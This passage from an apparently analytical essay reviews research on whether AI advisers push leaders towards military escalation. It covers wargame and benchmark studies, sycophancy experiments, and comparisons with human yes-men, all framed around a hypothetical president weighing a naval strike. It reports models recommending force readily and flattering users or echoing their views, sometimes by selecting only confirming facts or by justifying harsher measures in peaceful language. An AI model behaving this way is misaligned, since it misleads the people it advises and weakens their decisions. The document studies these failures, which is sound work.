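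All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, its behavior in Payne's games depended heavily on the scenario, and it always launched when the board game was played in English. Baseline hawkishness therefore seems to depend on the setting as much as on the model. A government that picks an adviser based on one benchmark could get quite different advice in a real crisis.

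### Wording that pushes towards force or restraint

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated the dispute over Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds, choosing among eight actions such as offers, appeals to institutions, economic pressure and military posturing. In the games played in English, 10.7 per cent of choices were escalatory under a neutral prompt. The rate rose to 28.6 per cent when the prompt framed an American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility. Every model's rate increased, Claude Opus 4.7's the least and Kimi K2.6's the most. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenlanders' right to self-determination, the overall rate was 10.9 per cent.

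These numbers come from poor data. A program that stood in for the real models produced 317 of the 2,572 English games, by the paper's own classification. The main analysis seems to include those games, since its 77,137 choices equal 30 per game across all 2,572, minus 23 exclusions. The simulator also recorded a cooperative offer whenever a model failed to reply. The direction of the result is plausible, but its exact size is unreliable. The experiment also changed how the prompt described the situation, and the models had no leader whose opinion they could echo.

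Wording can push models towards restraint as well. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reran a version of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. These were the average escalation scores per country over ten runs of each version:

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Think privately about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
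| Think privately about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

A summary of research on escalation, also about 50 words long, reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Lowering it makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is restrained. A model that would recommend a strike 60 per cent of the time at a normal temperature might recommend it nearly always at a low one.

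The study concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because such simple measures work so well. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, since the study tested one small model. If a short instruction to think about de-escalation can more than halve escalation, a short instruction from an angry president to think about punishing a neighbouring country might increase it. The study did not test such instructions.

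### Peaceful explanations for harsher choices

Models can describe forceful measures in peaceful language, so a leader's staff may not be able to spot hawkish advice by its tone. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and options that students received in four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models chose economic, security and political measures for each government or organisation and explained every choice. Stability and de-escalation was the most common main theme, appearing in about a third of the explanations. Yet in the three exercises with two rounds, every model chose more severe measures in the second.

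The students also became harsher, so this may have been a reasonable response to the exercises. But the models were probably not reacting to other players' moves, because they were prompted to answer for both rounds in a single reply. The peaceful theme also covered more than its label suggested. GPT-4o sorted the explanations under instructions that grouped deterrence and "signaling to adversaries" with avoiding escalation, so an argument for sending warships to deter an attack could have counted as de-escalation.

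Adl and Williams describe a similar pattern in one of the Greenland games. Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score in a sample of 120 games, but it justified its moves in legal and institutional language and had few detected lies. The staff paper the president received, with its accurate passage on the right of self-defence, would fit this pattern. A reader who checked it for belligerent language or false statements would find nothing wrong.

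### Hawkish with everyone, or only with hawks

The studies differ in what they varied:

| Study | Model's role | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight invented countries | Model, starting scenario |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Players in a US–China crisis | Model, scenario |
| Payne | National leader | Model, scenario, deadline, side |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Model, country, threat and advocacy |
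| Touchent | Adviser | Model, language, need to launch |
| Adl and Williams | Governments and NATO | Model, coercive or legal framing |
| *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* | Eight invented countries | Instructions, temperature |
| Solopova and colleagues | Analyst choosing for each side | Model, exercise, round |

Together they make a good case that some models recommend threats or force too readily, at least in some settings. That would be dangerous under any president. A government could detect this tendency by asking neutral questions before it bought the system, and then choose another model or change the instructions.

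A model that recommends escalation only to users who already favor it would pass the same inspection, because officials who typed in neutral questions would get measured answers. The same model would give a president inclined to escalate a case for bombing the naval base.

The two dangers can also mask each other. A model that recommends a launch every time, as GPT-5.2 did in the English board game, cannot become more hawkish when the president is angry. Touchent found a similar pattern with language. Switching to Japanese reduced launches only in some of the models that did not always recommend a launch in English. A leader's opinion probably matters most on questions where the model's answers vary, such as the 24 per cent of prompts on which models in the benchmark switched between nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

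The evidence on whether models become more hawkish with hawkish users is indirect and mixed. Assistants agree more with users who sound convinced, and small changes of wording can shift what they do in a simulated crisis. But most models in the benchmark barely reacted to officials who wanted a nuclear strike, and o4-mini never backed an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division. At least one current model very probably becomes more hawkish when advising a hawkish president, but the shift could be two percentage points or forty, and the argument depends heavily on its size.

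### The missing experiment

An experiment to settle this would be fairly easy to run. It would be a paired-prompt test in which a model advises a head of government. For the sinking of the patrol ship, each prompt would give the same account of the evidence and say that the leader wants to keep the reef, protect the sailors and deter attacks. The versions would differ by one sentence:

| Version | Added sentence |
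|---|---|
| No opinion | None |
| Leader for force | "I think we should strike the naval base." |
| Leader for restraint | "I think we should wait for the divers' report." |
| Official for force | "An official thinks we should strike the naval base." |
| Official for restraint | "An official thinks we should wait for the divers' report." |
| New evidence | "A hydrophone recorded a torpedo's motor just before the ship sank." |

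The official's opinions would show whether the model defers to the leader in particular or gives too much weight to any opinion in the prompt. If the president's opinion, without evidence, changes the model's recommendations as much as the recording does, the model is deferring too much.

Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios, 76 of which are about escalation. Running six versions of each scenario 20 times would take 9,120 replies per model, or about 73,000 for eight models, less than a fifth of what the benchmark collected. If the effect of the leader's opinion varied by about 15 percentage points between scenarios, the average gap between two versions would have a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The experiment would clearly detect a 10-point gap but could miss a 3-point one.

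The scenarios would need some changes. Most should concern conventional force, partly because several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike. Researchers should count refusals separately, since a model that refuses only when the leader wants to attack is restraining that leader. The menu should include options the benchmark left out, such as private talks or a request for more information. Models should also estimate each option's odds of success and be free to write a full staff paper, so that researchers can see whether the models inflate the odds of the leader's favourite or leave out the alternatives.

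The tests should also continue past the first answer, because a model might hold its position in its first reply and abandon it in its third. The leader could object without offering new facts, for instance by writing that the country must not look weak. Some runs should use an angry, hastily typed message and reproduce the set-up of a real leader's office.

If the leader's call for a strike increased the model's recommendations of force much more than the official's call did, the second premise would hold for that model. If both calls increased them equally, the model would be following any opinion it was given rather than deferring to the leader. A president who consulted it alone would get the same bad advice, but to prevent this, staff would have to remove opinions from every memo as well as from the president's question. If neither call made much difference, the premise would fail for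 that model, and any remaining worry about it would have to rest on how readily it recommends force to anyone.

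## Whether agreeable advice changes decisions

The argument's fourth premise is that an assistant's agreement changes a leader's judgement from what it would have been without the AI. Experiments on this have tested members of the public, not leaders, and the results seem to conflict. People who discussed a quarrel with an agreeable AI became surer that they were in the right, but people who consulted one about money or policy tended to move away from their first inclination. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compared the agreeable AI with different alternatives.

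### Personal quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models side with the people who consult them. Across 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 per cent higher, according to the paper, and its summary reports that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did.

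The average of 48 per cent must be a difference in percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives those differences as 38 to 55 percentage points. The human rate is 39 per cent, so the models' average is about 87 per cent, more than twice as high. If the 48 per cent were a relative increase, the models' average would be about 58 per cent. The 49 is probably also in points, since the paper's figures for its three sets of messages are 48, 51 and 47, which average about 49.

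The 87 per cent covers only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model was 885 of the 3,027. The 51 per cent is how often models sided with Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The human rate was zero only because Cheng and colleagues had picked posts with that verdict. Rates for individual models ranged from 18 per cent for Google's Gemini to 79 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen.

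Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their behaviour either as justified or as unjustified. Approval had these effects, compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7:

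| | Imagined quarrel (first experiment) | Imagined quarrel (second experiment) | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person. About 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones. The effects on ratings were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people had far more information about their own quarrel than the AI had.

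People trusted the approving AI 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a person had written the reply. The other half knew that an AI had written it and trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, as the president considered the staff paper on the night of the sinking.

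These experiments had no neutral AI for comparison. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often interpreted replies meant to be neutral as unstated approval. The gap could therefore exist because approval made people surer of themselves, because disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one study of 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral AI, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. In a separate three-week study, users of the sycophantic AI felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral AI, though they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.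 The two teams measured different things, but the comparison suggests that disapproval accounted for much of the effect in the *Science* experiments.

### Political opinions and a number puzzle

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Inflate People's Perceptions That They Are "Better than Average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, some with one that challenged them, and some with the standard version. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

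Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating version of the chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group, while the challenging version made them 2.28 points less extreme. Validation also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, but they followed one short conversation about an issue on which most Americans already had a view. The standard version, with no special instructions, did not make opinions significantly more extreme. This matters because a head of government who opens an ordinary chatbot gets the standard version.

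The third experiment separated validation from facts. A sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme opinions than a disagreeable one only when both offered facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports something similar for ranked-choice voting, a reform few people know much about. One-sided information had a strong effect on opinions, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller one. So a staff paper with no praise in it, like the president's, could be about as persuasive as one full of compliments, as long as its precedents were selected to support the reader's view.

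*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, tests that kind of selection with a classic puzzle. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how sure they were, and an AI then gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 2, 8, 14, which refutes it.

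| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Standard GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People did about as badly with standard GPT-5.1 as with the version that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Random examples made people five times as likely to find the rule. They also made people far less confident, which was appropriate because most still hadn't found it.

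The experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show that GPT-5.1 left people worse off than if they had thought alone. The task took about five minutes and the stakes were low. People also dropped out most often when the examples were random, which could have affected the comparison. Still, every example the standard model gave fit the rule, and people became more confident in a wrong answer. A president who asks an AI for precedents could likewise get only accurate ones and become more confident in a mistaken judgment.

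### Thirty decisions, with and without an AI

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, is the most direct test of the fourth premise, because it also includes decisions people made without any AI. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much money to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided right away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Everyone faced each condition three or four times, in random order. Most of the decisions involved real money.

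The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Sixty-two per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when the consideration supported that leaning. In each of the 30 tasks, it also agreed with participants and flattered them more often than not.

Yet the ordinary chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together. Without an AI, their choices were 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary) apart on average. Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and the two sides moved by almost the same amount. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in most of them the change was too small to be sure of. When a question had a correct answer, people came closer to it after talking to the chatbot.

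Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to drive people apart. Just before that question, the survey asked whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have influenced their answers. Still, the finding seems to have surprised the field.

The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 per cent, and the gap between the two sides hardly narrowed. So sycophancy pushed people towards their first leaning. The useful information in the ordinary chatbot's replies outweighed that push, but with the more sycophantic chatbot the two roughly cancelled out. Neither chatbot left people further apart than having no AI did.

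To check whether other models were more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 models from 17 companies, including several leading models as of September 2026. Every model gave more support than opposition, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the enhanced one. Sycophancy had not trended upward since 2024.

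This is good evidence against the fourth premise for everyday decisions, but weaker evidence about the president. The opening messages described each problem evenly and ended with a mild "I'm leaning toward". The president told the model that the neighbour had murdered the sailors and asked why a strike was right. Models agree more with people who sound convinced, so an ordinary model might treat the president more the way the enhanced chatbot treated participants.

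The chatbot also made people more confident that they had chosen well, including on questions with no correct answer. They did not become more confident that their first leaning had been right, so the chatbot was not simply entrenching their initial views. Even so, a president who moved from a large strike to a smaller one and felt surer of that choice might be less willing to listen when the minister arrived.

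### Why the findings differ

| Study | Subject | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal quarrels | An AI that disapproved | Belief in being right, willingness to repair |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | A neutral AI | Blame, perspective-taking, certainty |
| Rathje and colleagues | US politics | A chat about pets | Extremity and certainty of opinions |
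| Batista and Griffiths | A number puzzle | An AI giving random examples | Finding the rule, confidence |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic and social decisions | No AI | Choices |

The studies probably disagree mostly because they made different comparisons. The fourth premise is about deciding with an AI instead of without one. Only the last study and the one on politics come close to testing that, and in both, standard models either made people more moderate or had no clear effect. The studies with alarming results for standard models or their equivalent compared them with something better at challenging people.

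The alarming results are still relevant, because the right comparison depends on what the AI replaces, and that will vary from one leader's office to another. If the president would otherwise have sat alone until the minister arrived, the right comparison is with having no adviser. But if the president would have phoned an ambassador who thought the strike was foolish, the comparison is with a critic, and the quarrel experiments are a better guide.

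Feeling more right about a quarrel is also a different outcome from refusing to apologise, and neither is much like ordering an attack. People can feel more strongly that they are right and still make the same choice, or they can make a more moderate choice and feel surer of it.

It is less clear how much the subject of the decision matters. When someone asks an AI about a quarrel, the other side is absent from the conversation, and Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention its perspective. The other side is also absent when a leader seeks advice in a crisis, and the president's staff paper gave the neighbour's response a single sentence. In most economic decisions, by contrast, an AI can point out something the person has overlooked. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, or between decisions that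 depended on what other people would do and those that did not. They accept that agreement could do more harm where people's identities are at stake.

### What a leader should learn from agreement

A simple calculation can help judge how much an adviser's agreement should change a leader's mind. Suppose a president is 60 per cent sure that a neighbouring country will yield if the navy strikes. Half the time, the AI adviser repeats the president's view. Otherwise it gives its own assessment of whether the country will yield, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The president can't tell which it is doing.

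If the neighbour would in fact yield, the adviser agrees with the president 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90 per cent of the time. If it wouldn't, the adviser still agrees 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should therefore raise the president's confidence to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 69 per cent.

A president who believes the adviser is honest would use 80 and 20 per cent instead of 90 and 60, and would become 86 per cent confident instead of 69. The extra 17 points are overconfidence, caused by not knowing that the adviser sometimes echoes the president's view.

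Disagreement works differently. The adviser never disagrees while echoing, so it disagrees 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent of the time if the neighbour would yield and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. The president's confidence should fall to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 27 per cent.

After a warning, the president's estimate should fall to 27 per cent however often the adviser echoes, as long as it sometimes doesn't, because the halves cancel out. A warning from a known flatterer therefore deserves as much weight as one from an honest adviser, but it comes less often. If the president's initial 60 per cent is accurate, an honest adviser would disagree 44 per cent of the time and this one disagrees 22 per cent of the time. The president can correct for overconfidence by giving the adviser's agreement less weight, but still won't receive the warnings an honest adviser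 would have given.

What this does to the chance of a strike depends on how sure the president needs to be:

| Confidence needed to strike | No adviser | Honest adviser | Echoing adviser, president discounts | Echoing adviser, president takes it as honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 56% | 78% | 78% |
| 65% | 0% | 56% | 78% | 78% |
| 75% | 0% | 56% | 0% | 78% |

In the first row, the president would have struck without the adviser, and even a sycophantic adviser prevents some strikes because it occasionally disagrees. In the second, the president would have held back, and the adviser makes a strike likely even though the president discounts its agreement correctly. In the third, the decision depends on whether the president discounts that agreement. So an agreeable adviser is most dangerous to a leader who leans towards force but is still hesitating, since one who has already decided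 to attack can hardly become more likely to do so.

The example also suggests another reading of the quarrel experiments. A president who discounted flattery perfectly would still end up at 69 per cent after agreement and 27 per cent after disagreement, a gap of 42 points. A large gap between people who received approval and those who received disapproval therefore doesn't show that the approval fooled anyone, since we would expect one even if everyone discounted flattery sensibly.

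### Can users discount flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann think that users can mostly correct for sycophancy. In their account, people who are used to chatbots expect some flattery and allow for it, so an ordinary level does little harm on average. A sycophantic AI will still mislead people who don't expect flattery, or who expect less than it gives. Two of their results fit this account. The gap narrowed less with the enhanced chatbot, and people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than people who used it less. But frequent users may differ from others in many ways, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone was consciously allowing for flattery.

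The earlier example can show why it matters whether leaders allow for an adviser's echoing. Suppose there are two leaders with opposite leanings, one 60 per cent sure that the neighbour will yield and the other 40 per cent sure, and that the neighbour would yield half the time. Each consults an adviser that echoes them half the time. The leaders start 20 points apart and end up about 17 points apart on average if they discount for the echoing, but 42 points apart if they take the advice as honest. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved closer together, like the leaders who discount.

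However, their account may overstate how much a leader can recover by discounting advice. A leader who knows that an adviser always adds ten points to the odds of success can subtract ten to get the adviser's real estimate. An adviser who echoes the leader is harder to correct for, because the echo replaces the adviser's own assessment. A staff paper that leaves out the neighbour's submarines is more like an echo, because the president may suspect that something is missing but can't work out from the paper what it is.

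Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They simulated perfectly rational users who each began with even odds on a question and discussed it with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round the user stated an opinion, and the chatbot replied either impartially or with whatever claim, true or false, would most support that opinion. They counted a user as spiralling if the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

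Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial almost never spiralled when it was. They spiralled more often as more of its replies became sycophantic, and half of them spiralled when every reply was. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced spiralling but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was. These users spiralled far less. When between 10 and 50 per cent of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the rate fell because constant flattery is easy to spot. Informed users fared worse with a chatbot that chose only among true statements than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

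The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A standard theorem on random processes limits how often informed users can become sure of something false. If a user starts at even odds and has accurate expectations about how sycophantic chatbots are, the chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of something false is at most 1 in 99. The chance can be higher at particular levels of sycophancy, but only if it is lower at others. So informed users can spiral, but rarely, and on average they are not misled. Conlon and Schwardmann measured averages, so their experiment could easily miss a rare disaster, which matters when the user commands a navy.

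The evidence mostly suggests that real people don't discount a chatbot's agreement as the informed users do. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, which is almost the reverse of sensible discounting. In their first experiment, validation and challenge also shifted opinions by similar amounts, whereas people who discounted agreement should have moved more when challenged. This is only a hint, because the experiment measured political opinions rather than probabilities.

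*Warning Labels Shift Perceptions of Sycophantic AI, but Not Its Influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people. One said only that the adviser was an AI, another disclosed that it was sycophantic, and a third also warned that sycophancy can harm relationships and well-being. The more explicit labels made people trust the AI less and consider it less objective, but it influenced them as much as before. In the example, the label should have moved a president from 86 per cent back towards 69.

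People may learn to discount flattery through experience and not from being told about it. Or they may be able to discount flattery about an investment but not about their own conduct. Nobody has run both kinds of experiment on the same people, so it's hard to choose between these explanations.

### Do people want more agreement?

If leaders preferred sycophantic advisers, they would choose them, and the models they used would be more sycophantic than average. In a further study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which, and then picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

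Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. Their participants rated the enhanced chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that users always want more flattery. People seem to like an AI that is on their side but lose interest when it offers nothing else. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that people value truthfulness in principle even though their ratings can reward agreement.

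Participants in the 30 decisions also preferred to consult the AI on questions that were complex or had a correct answer, and were less keen to consult it on moral ones. A leader who followed that pattern would ask the AI about missile ranges but leave it to people to decide whether to strike. But leaders' preferences aren't typical, and a leader who chooses advisers who agree with them may well want an AI that agrees too.

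### What carries over to leaders

High stakes might make leaders more careful. A president has more reason to check a claim than a participant playing for three dollars, and more people to check it with. But a president with ten minutes to decide may check less. The quarrel experiments deliberately used fairly minor conflicts, and the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied involved small sums, so neither shows how people treat agreeable advice when lives depend on it.

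A president's expertise could help or hurt. A president who has negotiated with the neighbour for years may see that a staff paper has misjudged it. But agreeable advice moderated people in the 30 decisions largely because the AI's answers included useful points they had not considered. On the night of the sinking, the model can draw on some history and law, but its only information about the wreck is what the president typed. If its assessment of the neighbour were right only 55 per cent of the time instead of 80, agreement should raise the president's confidence from 60 to 62 per cent, and disagreement should lower it only to 55. The model would add little to what the president already knew, but a president who overrated it would still go to 86 per cent when it agreed. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that the reassuring result would hold in a crisis.

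Anger probably makes matters worse, though none of these experiments deliberately angered people before they consulted the AI. Angry people pay less attention to the quality of an argument, so an angry president would presumably be worse at discounting the adviser's agreement. An angry message may also draw more agreement than usual from the model. Suppose the president has learned from calmer conversations that the adviser echoes half the time, but it echoes 80 per cent of the time when the president is angry. Its agreement should then raise the president's confidence only to 63 per cent, but a president who still assumes the usual rate will raise it to 69 per cent.

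People who use an AI repeatedly can learn how much it flatters them if they get clear feedback. Someone who asks an AI about share prices finds out within months whether it was right. But a president may face only two or three serious crises in a term, and after a strike nobody can say for certain what waiting would have achieved. Asking the AI again on the same night can also do harm. A president who treated three agreeing answers as honest and independent assessments would go from 60 to 99 per cent confident, although all three may rest on the same typed account.

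Over longer periods, the greater danger may be that people stop consulting others, rather than that they become more certain. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic AI did not become more certain, but they felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. In another of their experiments, a single conversation with it made people feel they had already discussed the problem enough. The effect was small and concerned private problems, but a president who felt the same way might make a decision before hearing from the defence minister.

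Participants in these experiments could also change their minds without consequences, because they had only told a computer which way they were leaning and nobody held them to it. A president who has accused the neighbour of murder on television would lose face by accepting that a mine may have sunk the ship, so the same warning from an AI might change the president's private estimate but not the decision. An AI could do the most good before the speech, while the president can still act on an unwelcome answer.

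## Courtiers and yes-men compared with AI advisers

Economists, management scholars and historians have studied why human advisers agree with leaders and what harm this does. Their work helps to separate the familiar dangers of an AI adviser from the new ones. A yes-man, a subordinate who reports what the superior already thinks, usually has a career to protect. An AI model has none, which removes one reason to flatter but also some reasons to be honest.

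### Why honest reporting stops paying

Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subordinates can have a reason to conform even when their superior only wants the truth. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss and a worker each estimate some unknown quantity. The worker's estimate improves with effort, and the boss wants to reward it. If nobody will ever learn more about the quantity, the boss can judge the worker only by how close the worker's report comes to the boss's own, rougher estimate.

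Suppose the president wants to know how many missiles the neighbour could still fire after a strike on its naval base. A naval analyst can work it out by studying the question all night, but the president can't see how hard the analyst works and will decide on promotions before anyone knows the true number. The president therefore rewards the analyst for giving a figure close to the president's own private impression.

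This works well as long as the analyst doesn't know what the president thinks. The president's impression is imprecise but unbiased, so the analyst's best chance of matching it is to study the question carefully and report the result honestly. Honest reporting is no longer the best strategy once the analyst picks up a hint of the president's view, perhaps from an aide who heard the president talking.

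Say that the study is typically off by 5 missiles and the president's impression by 10, and that the hint typically misses the president's real impression by 5. (These are standard deviations of independent errors.) The study gives 40 missiles, and the hint is that the president thinks about 16. How much weight the analyst should give the hint depends on the goal:

- To be right about the missiles: 5² / (5² + 10² + 5²) = 17 per cent
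- To match the president: (5² + 10²) / (5² + 10² + 5²) = 83 per cent

An analyst who cared only about accuracy would report 36 missiles, because the president's impression is weak evidence, but one who wanted the promotion would report 20.

The hint also leaves the analyst almost no reason to spend the night on the study, which removes five-sixths of the uncertainty about the missiles, measured as variance, but only one-sixth of the uncertainty about the president's opinion. The president can't easily correct the report either. A president who knew the analyst's formula, but not exactly what the analyst had heard, could reduce their own typical error only from 10 missiles to about 9.3, while the unshaded study would have reduced it to about 4.5.

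Prendergast concludes that employers may do better to give up performance pay to keep workers honest, and that the urge to conform is likely to leave more decisions to the people at the top. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can produce both effort and honesty. In the example, the president could work out the study's figure by learning exactly what the analyst had heard (6 × 20 − 5 × 16 = 40), though an analyst who wants a promotion might not want to admit it.

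Another reply, *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001), argues that the real problem is in government, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Bad estimates also have consequences in war, but the president would learn the true number of missiles only after ordering the strike.

### From promotions to ratings

Training on users' ratings can create the same incentive, because a user who can't check an answer may rate it partly by how well it fits what they already think. The analyst had only an aide's gossip as a hint of the president's opinion, but a president who types that the neighbour murdered the sailors gives the model an exact one. When the hint is exact, the formula for matching the president puts all the weight on the president's opinion.

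Prendergast's remedy has a rough counterpart too, because a developer can stop rewarding agreement. The developer has more freedom to do this than the boss, because a model works without the prospect of promotion, while the boss has to reward hidden effort and agreement is the only available sign of it.

An analyst adapts to one president, who could get franker advice by rewarding it, whereas an AI model learned its habits from strangers' ratings, and the president may never rate any of its answers. Many users also enjoy being agreed with, while the boss in Prendergast's theory does not. But people who rate chatbots often reward accuracy too, and that boss has no way to reward accuracy separately from agreement.

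Leaders may also lose less information when a model conforms than when a human adviser does. Only the analyst had the figure of 40 missiles, and the shaded report hid it. The model has no such private finding on the night of the sinking, but it could still withhold useful general knowledge, such as how often a quick strike has widened a dispute.

### Flattered chief executives

Prendergast's theory is about what subordinates do, while Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied how flattery affects the person who receives it. In January 2001 they surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies, along with managers and directors who dealt with them. The analysis covers 451 chief executives and 3,135 of these colleagues. On average, colleagues reported that they had slightly exaggerated the executive's insight in a compliment between three and four times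 in the past year, and had expressed agreement with an opinion they didn't fully share about as often.

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence as the gap between how executives rated their own judgement and leadership and how colleagues rated them. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. Overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly, and the bad results then tended to continue. In companies already performing poorly, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery eventually made the chief executive 64 per cent more likely to be dismissed.

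This was a survey, so it can't prove that flattery caused the overconfidence. The results held when Park and colleagues adjusted for earlier overconfidence and for narcissism, which makes some other explanations less likely. But the simple correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so flattery on its own would account for about 6 per cent of the differences in overconfidence between executives.

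Flattered executives made mistakes even though they heard about as much bad news as other executives did. Park and colleagues suggest that flattery changed how they explained the bad news, leading them to blame the market or the people carrying out the plan. Similarly, a president could read every report of a failing campaign and carry on because an AI adviser had said the plan was sound but poorly executed.

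Fear can't explain most of this flattery either. Subordinates were a small share of the potential flatterers for most executives, and the effects came mainly from managers and directors at other companies, who stood to gain favours such as recommendations for board seats. That makes the study more relevant to AI, which has no reason to fear the president. The study also suggests that the main danger is persistence rather than aggression, because flattery might keep a president committed to an existing policy, whether that is bombing or waiting for a neighbour to calm down.

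### Saddam Hussein's court

Saddam Hussein's officers hid bad news from him, mainly out of fear. After the 2003 invasion, American researchers collected Iraqi state records and interviewed his former ministers and generals. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a US military study, uses these records and interviews to reconstruct how he made decisions about war.

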